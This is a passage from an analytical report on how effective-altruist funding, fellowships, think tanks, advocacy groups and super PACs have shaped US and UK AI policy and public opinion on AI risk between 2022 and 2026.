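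Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows that the institute received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both hold accounts for individual donors, who recommend where the money goes, and the filings don't name those donors. The money could have come from Moskovitz, from people with no connection to effective altruism, or from both. A much smaller gift of $104,741 came from the American arm of Giving What We Can.

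Horizon's fundraising policy commits it to working independently of donors and refusing money from anyone who appears to want a specific policy outcome. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine told Politico that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The Daily Caller News Foundation reprinted his statement.

This is a firewall against instructions from donors. A fellow can still work on subjects in which a donor has an interest, because the host alone decides what the fellow works on. The firewall also has little effect on donors with broad aims, since someone who wants more people in government to take AI seriously can give to Horizon without mentioning any bill.

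### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI. His three chief allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow who worked on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

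Open Philanthropy had published its list of the 2022 class, so Lazzaro was unfair to call this influence covert. The list named Heinrich's first fellow, Max Katz, gave his previous employer as the chipmaker Nvidia, and described his duties as technology, energy and support for the Senate AI Caucus. But a list on a funder's website is weak disclosure, because a visitor to Heinrich's office would have to know that it existed.

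Lazzaro gives the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for the arrangement. The act lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks the arrangement is improper even if it is legal, because fellows may work on policies in which their funders have an interest. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". "Industry" is a loose word for a philanthropic funder, though Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic. Stretton's objection applies even if no one has behaved badly, just as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case even if she is sure she would be fair.

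Horizon replied that it does not run the fellowship to advance any particular policy and does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told the *Chronicle* that fellows and their hosts set their own agenda. This is a good answer to the charge of lobbying, but Stretton's complaint is about the funder's interest, which exists whatever Horizon intends. A class of fellows can also share an outlook without any screening, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to leave a better-paid job to work on AI policy. Critics of the movement have also emphasized a separate charge, that the arrangement helps AI companies.

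Politico showed that fellows worked in important offices and, in some cases, which subjects they covered. This is enough to raise Stretton's question, but it is not evidence that a fellow added or removed a clause in a bill.

### The *Examiner*'s follow-up

The *Examiner* looked more closely at the fellows' work. By November 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two profiles on Horizon's site mentioned export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. One fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist, worked at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls and studied whether they could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

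The newspaper also pointed to Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow. His office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national-security hawks with no interest in effective altruism want the same controls, so a Republican senator could propose such a bill without a fellow's influence.

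The fellows do not all agree with the donors. A source close to Horizon told the *Examiner* that the fellows' opinions on export controls and effective altruism vary widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

To prove that a funded adviser influenced a bill, someone would need drafts that show who wrote each clause, or an account from a colleague who saw it happen. Both are hard to get because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Reporters can use the Act to request an agency's emails, but they have to rely on leaks to get a senator's.

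### Older fellowships, and why offices accept them

Outside organizations paid for congressional advisers long before effective altruism existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. TechCongress, which places technologists there, has had 123 fellows in ten years and hoped to add 20 in 2026, according to its *Meet the Fellows*. Joseph Keller, a member of Open Philanthropy's first class, had earlier been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation.

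Industry has also funded advisers. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays another Politico report, from December 2023, which found that five technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, had supplied about 35% of the money for a group of AAAS fellows working on AI. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid some staff of the White House science office. Winters (2022) pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

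The financial interest is clearer in these cases than in Horizon's, because Microsoft and Google would have had to obey any AI rules the fellows helped write. Open Philanthropy sells no AI, although its main donor, Moskovitz, had a financial interest through his stake in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy does have strong opinions about AI, unlike the typical scientific society that places a chemist in a Senate office.

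Offices take the help because they lack expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from June 2026, traces much of the shortage to the 1990s, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports in 23 years under a politically balanced board. Since 2019 a science team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has done part of that work and grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says congressional aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". An adviser who understands the technology could have a lot of influence in an office like that, regardless of who pays the adviser's salary.

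The best argument for Horizon is that without outside fellows, aides would depend more on company briefings. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The argument comes here from a newsletter whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also backed Horizon. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for brain power when it "can just hire it itself". One estimate in the article is that a modern replacement for the closed office would cost about $100 million.

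### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and to hand over the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department chose another threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

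RAND, an old research organisation that does most of its work for the federal government, helped with the drafting. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and later worked in Biden's White House. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had sent the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, that contains the main points. According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on potential risks from advanced AI.

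According to the *Examiner*, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had given the Senate in September 2023. This match is much weaker evidence than the drafts, because Alstott testified about six weeks before the signing, when the White House was already preparing the order. RAND may have been recommending measures that officials had already chosen.

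A RAND spokesperson played down the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) includes another statement, which describes RAND's purpose as researching important topics and sharing the results. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with his staff having written drafts.

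Cruz's letter is partisan and goes too far in places. It calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it never was, and treats the reporting rules as a plan for censorship. But RAND disputed only the extent of its involvement in writing Section 4, which makes this the best-documented case of an EA-funded organisation influencing the text of a federal measure. It remains unclear how much of the drafting Open Philanthropy's grants paid for, and whether officials would have written much the same rule without RAND.

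The rule ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A RAND paper from April 2024, which Cruz quotes, had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and advised Congress to consider legislation.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show how Ben Buchanan, the Biden adviser whom Ezra Klein interviewed in 2025, entered the White House. Matheny hired him from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021.

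Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip controls. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The *Examiner* conceded that ties to CSET do not mean donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Still, Open Philanthropy's money helped build the think tank where he worked on AI before joining the government. This is a real but slow form of influence, and any funder of a university policy centre has some of it.

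### Sunak's advisers and the British institute

In Britain, the people with EA ties worked directly for the government. Critics objected to their earlier grants, jobs and friendships, but did not claim that an outside body paid their government salaries.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The government's account of the meeting, reproduced in the EA Forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The next month Sunak put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new taskforce on the most capable AI models. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth said AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". The taskforce, modelled on the one that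 bought Covid vaccines, had the same kind of delegated authority to make decisions quickly.

Just before Sunak's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published an investigation by the campaigning nonprofit The Citizens. It named two people with substantial EA ties:

- David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies and mentored people for 80,000 Hours.
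- Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and was living with Holden Karnofsky when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, where Christiano then worked. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's research centre, which became a partner for the summit.

The article also objected to industry ties. Yoshua Bengio, also a member, led a research institute in Montreal that had taken $10 million from Google since 2016. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind. Clifford was also Sunak's representative for the summit and chaired a government research agency. The UK government presented these overlapping posts as a sign of good coordination.

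The government department responsible for the taskforce did not answer when *Byline Times* asked how its conflict-of-interest rules worked. It should have answered, because Christiano's ties were close enough that the public needed to know whether he took part in decisions about his former employer or his own centre. But the article cites no minutes or drafts showing that an adviser changed a policy. Company chiefs had raised existential risk with Sunak before Hogarth was appointed, and Bengio had publicly come to share Krueger and Christiano's concern about it.

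Opponents thought the government's choice of advisers revealed its priorities. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) accused it of concentrating on a "far-off apocalypse" at the expense of present risks. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* gave the critics some support. Shortly before hosting a summit on more distant dangers, the government had dismissed eight experts whose board had once seemed likely to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms.

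According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, governments and developers agreed at Bletchley to test new models, and participants commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science. The taskforce became the permanent AI Safety Institute, still under Hogarth. Its remit was wider than its critics had feared. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme risk" of losing control of AI completely.

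Sunak lost office in July 2024. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) dealt with his application for a paid post at Anthropic. A job two years after the summit is poor evidence of why he held the summit, but it is fair to question the motives of former ministers who go to work for companies they dealt with in office.

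Labour kept the institute after replacing his government, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. It now focuses more on crime and national security, and no longer on bias. Ministers exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete with AI companies for staff. It can therefore hire specialists with public money, whereas an American senator might take a fellow from Horizon.

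## What elected officials did with the argument

Lawmakers hear about AI from constituents and company chiefs as well as from columnists and funded advisers, and they can try a chatbot for themselves. Nobody has shown that a column about catastrophic AI risk changed a vote in Congress or a state legislature, and the dates are sometimes evidence against such an effect. It is easier to document who helped to write a bill and who paid for an election campaign, and those records include a few organisations with effective altruist funding.

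### Ted Lieu

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the Los Angeles area with a degree in computer science, published an essay in *The New York Times* called "I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out." Lieu had ChatGPT, then two months old, write the opening paragraph, in which autonomous weapons roam the streets. His own examples were more ordinary, such as facial recognition errors. He wanted a federal agency to regulate AI, but he thought Congress knew too little to design one, so he proposed that a commission advise it first.

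Lieu wrote as a programmer reacting to the technology, and ChatGPT's release is the most obvious reason for the timing. Ezra Klein's best-known column on AI cannot have alarmed him, because it came out seven weeks later.

Lieu's clearest contact with the AI safety movement came that May, when he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy had funded the center, but Lieu had already been expressing alarm about AI publicly for four months. The statement may have made his general worry about unregulated AI more specific.

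Lieu had signed the extinction warning, but he did not accept the policy that campaigners drew from it. In 2024 he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a House task force on AI. In their report that December, they favoured gradual rules for particular uses of AI, mostly through the agencies that already oversaw each field. They did not ask for licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and Lieu came to doubt that a law on such models was needed.

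### Blumenthal, Hawley and Schumer

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee that questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 16 May 2023. Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term".

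In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. On 8 September the two senators published a framework for a law. Under it, an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or that used AI for risky purposes such as facial recognition. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not invoke the legal immunity that websites have for what their users post.

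The hearings explain most of the framework. Altman himself suggested licensing, and the scientists gave further reasons for it. Hawley had attacked large technology companies for years and published a book against them in 2021, so he needed little persuading to regulate AI companies. A fellow paid through Horizon also worked in Blumenthal's office, but nothing on record shows that the framework would have been different without that fellow.

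Congress never enacted the framework. In September 2025 the pair introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems. A year later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill.

Chuck Schumer moved more slowly, holding nine closed forums for senators between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first. Most of the others dealt with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and its speakers included Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, so senators heard directly from the AI safety movement.

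In May 2024, Schumer and his three allies on AI published their conclusions, which called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. All three allies had hosted Horizon fellows who worked on AI or a related subject. If donors had hoped those fellows would secure binding safety rules, the plan would have disappointed them, because its firmest figure was for research spending.

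### Scott Wiener's two bills

The best-documented link between an EA-funded organisation and a lawmaker's bill is in California, where Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill in California, which usually means they help draft it and lobby for it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group whose statement Lieu had signed. This connection is much closer than any between a columnist and a vote, although Open Philanthropy's grants to the center do not show who paid for its work on the bill.

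The other two sponsors had different origins. Encode Justice was a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, and Economic Security California Action worked on guaranteed income and corporate power.

Wiener has said that he took up the subject after talking with people in San Francisco who worked on AI. Many effective altruists live in the Bay Area, and some of them build AI. When a San Francisco senator listens to worried engineers, he is responding to constituents, some of whom belong to the movement. Nobody can cleanly separate the movement's influence on Wiener from that of his constituents.

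The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

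Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Critics objected that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems and might profit from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares in July 2024. The state senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 that May, and the assembly passed it in August.

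Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

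The group recommended openness about safety practices, reports of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around those ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and normally to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. They face fines of up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and new liability for disasters.

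One of SB 53's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, had a personal tie to effective altruism through its co-founder Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then run Bankman-Fried's main grantmaking fund. But the governor's experts shaped the law's contents more than its sponsors did. The sponsors had wanted much more in 2024, and they got roughly what the experts had endorsed.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report that Cuéllar helped to write, argues that how California carries out the law will matter in the rest of the country and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Legislators in other states can copy these laws without having read anything by an effective altruist.

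### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's law began with Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly who had a master's degree in computer science and had worked at the software company Palantir. He and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Their version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the text much closer to California's, and signed it that December. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

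Bores could follow the technical argument himself, and Wiener's bills had given him a model. The movement's documented help came later and supported his political career. When Bores ran for Congress in October 2025, Eric Neyman, a researcher at the centre Paul Christiano had founded, urged readers of the rationalist forum LessWrong to donate. Their donations rewarded Bores for a bill he had already written, so they cannot explain why he wrote it.

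### Bankman-Fried's money in 2022

Donors close to effective altruism had tried before to get a candidate elected to the House. Sam Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million in his own name during the 2022 elections, including $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group's stated cause was preventing pandemics.

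Protect Our Future spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn was an effective altruist who had worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford and at CSET. The committee spent more than $10 million on him, a huge sum for a House primary. His rivals objected that a cryptocurrency billionaire was trying to buy the seat. Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas.

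The committee did better with candidates who were already strong, such as Lucy McBath in Georgia. Flynn's defeat showed that money on this scale could make an unknown candidate famous without making him popular. It isn't evidence of how voters saw AI risk, because he campaigned mainly on pandemics and the local economy. FTX went bankrupt three days after the November election, so nobody learned what the winners would have done for their donor. Prosecutors later said that more than $100 million of customers' money had gone into political donations.

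### The super PACs of 2026

The money in 2026 came mainly from the AI industry, which was divided. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

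A rival network, Public First, followed within months. It supports tighter rules, and most of its known backing comes from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gifts from being used for elections, while Dario Amodei gave $1 million himself. An allied committee drew on employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

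Whether this counts as effective altruist money depends on how one classifies Anthropic. The company has old ties to the movement, but it has commercial interests as well as beliefs at stake when it helps to choose its own regulators. "AI safety money" fairly describes what the network asks for, but these records don't show enough about the donors to call it "EA money."

Stan puts total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker by the writer Molly White. Gage puts it at $72.3 million, citing a tracker run by *Transformer*, the newsletter that Tarbell publishes. By Gage's count, groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by the industry's side, though Leading the Future still had more than $20 million left at the end.

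Much of the spending was for or against Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the June primary for New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and together with its allies it spent nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Like Flynn, Bores lost even though outside groups spent far more to support him than to oppose him.

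Both networks could still boast of their records in the primaries. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, and that Public First's candidates had won every contest except Bores's. These figures mean little because, as White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, industry committees give small sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy goodwill and partly to improve their win rates.

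The contested races in November were a better test, and Leading the Future lost all three it entered. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews beat a Republican she called "Data Center Darline". Public First supported candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards. The Democrats it supported won, including Wiener, who took a House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, but most of the Republicans lost.

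That split suggests that party mattered more than AI. Public First wanted much the same from both sets of candidates, yet their results diverged in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Two other committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked ten candidates whom they tied to the AI industry, including Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed. All ten lost, but nine were Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

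Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear, even though their organisation would gain from claiming a victory. If AI did matter, voters seem to have been thinking about local concerns rather than extinction. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to anger about data centres, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on them. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill may not accept any part of the argument about AI risk. But a new member of Congress may see support for AI rules as politically safe whatever the voters' reasons were.

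### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI and had enacted none of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them in *Transformer*. Under each one, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block a dangerous one. The main differences are these:

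| Proposal | Authors | Who would test models | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

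The SAFE AI Act is closest to the classic argument about AI risk. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI centre could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and his co-authors think this would let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, which is the draft's biggest problem, according to the newsletter.

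Lawmakers' proposals changed a lot in half a year. In June, Trahan and Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's provisions for independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards, which were meant to keep rules from varying by state. None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

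Events are a good explanation for the change. Hugging Face was hacked in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. On 17 September, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The day before, Trahan and Beyer, both Democrats, had led a bipartisan demand for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released the outline of their own bill two months later.

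Groups from the AI safety movement were lobbying at the same time. On 16 September they sent the Senate a letter, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations and protection for state laws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute signed, but so did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The SAFE AI Act contains much of what they wanted, but as with RAND in 2023, the match does not show who wrote the text. The signatories gave the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as their reasons, so their lobbying and the events are not independent causes.

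Trahan's only documented contact with an EA-funded organisation is an essay she wrote for *Transformer*'s December series on the 2028 election. Her revised bill was already public that week, so the essay cannot explain why she proposed it. The series also included an essay by a Republican congressman, Nathaniel Moran.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder for the government to stop. Many AI safety advocates criticised the bill too. Hashim criticised Anthropic even though his newsletter's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close ties to the company. The dispute shows that Anthropic and the safety movement can want different laws, which complicates any account that treats them as a single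 lobby.

The Trump administration, though hostile to effective altruism, had arrived at some of the same measures on its own. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say Schiff's approval requirement in effect formalizes what the White House already does. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Officials who reject the movement can evidently still want powerful models checked before release.

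The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress that Democrats control.

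## Whether the coverage moved public opinion or crowded out present harms

Critics claim that EA-funded coverage made people afraid of AI, and that talk of extinction draws attention from harm AI is already doing. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But worry about AI rose most sharply around the release of ChatGPT, when the Tarbell fellowship was still small. A direct test of the second claim found that readers did not become less concerned about present harms.

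### What it would take to show agenda-setting

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea of agenda-setting during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the news those voters could see. The voters' ranking of the issues closely matched how prominently the news covered them. That doesn't prove the coverage shaped voters' priorities, because editors also cover what the public already cares about.

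Later researchers got round this by controlling the coverage. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed policy subjects, and randomly chose the weeks when the stories would run. They reported in *Science* in 2017 that people posted more about a subject on social media just after the outlets covered it.

To show that EA-funded coverage moved public opinion, a researcher would first have to count an outlet's AI stories before and after a grant. The researcher would then have to show that people who saw the extra stories moved AI up their list of concerns, and that similar people who missed them did not. National polls can't make that comparison, but they can provide evidence against the theory if fear of AI rose before the coverage expanded or stayed level while it grew.

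### Polls before and after ChatGPT

Our World in Data warns that long-run, comparable figures on public opinion of AI are rare, but YouGov (2023) has asked people in Britain since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023. Future Perfect had been publishing for more than three years by February 2022, but mainly for Americans, so the small change up to then is only mild evidence that its coverage did not affect opinion.

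During the 15 months in which the British figure rose ten points, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The poll can't show how much each event contributed to the rise. But donors who worry about AI risk had funded both the institute and the center, so their money may have moved opinion by creating widely covered news, a different route from paying journalists.

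In the United States, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, including in June 2026, although the Tarbell fellowship more than doubled the size of its class between 2024 and 2025. The fellowship could still have had an effect if people would otherwise have warmed to AI as they got used to it. But the rise in concern came before the fellowship's expansion, which makes it harder to argue that the fellowship caused it.

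By contrast, Gallup's polling with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

Poll results are less clear when the questions are about extinction itself. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Some people objected that earlier questions had primed respondents, so YouGov repeated the poll with the questions in a different order, let people answer that extinction was impossible, and listed eight other threats. The result was again 46%. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

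The share of respondents concerned that AI could cause human extinction was 43% in November 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June (YouGov, 2025). Concern was therefore about the same after two years of coverage, including the first Tarbell stories.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", a much higher share than in YouGov's polling. The wording may explain much of the gap. Someone can be concerned that AI could threaten survival without being concerned that it will end the human race, so the 73% doesn't continue YouGov's trend.

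Some of the rise is probably real. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. This is the best polling evidence that the coverage had an effect, because liberals are more likely to read Vox and *The New York Times*. But one would expect the same split if people were taking cues from a Republican president who champions the AI industry.

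Other polls fit the second explanation. In late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after President Trump had called AI risk a hoax, AP-NORC asked a similar question and found figures of 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. The pollsters used different wording and methods, so the apparent fall among Republicans is only suggestive.

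AP-NORC's overall figure of 64% was not a sudden reaction to that month's news either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already said the same in February, months before hackers' AI agents broke into Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

### What people are afraid of

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs rather than extinction. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who could picture self-driving lorries running day and night in place of drivers like him. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

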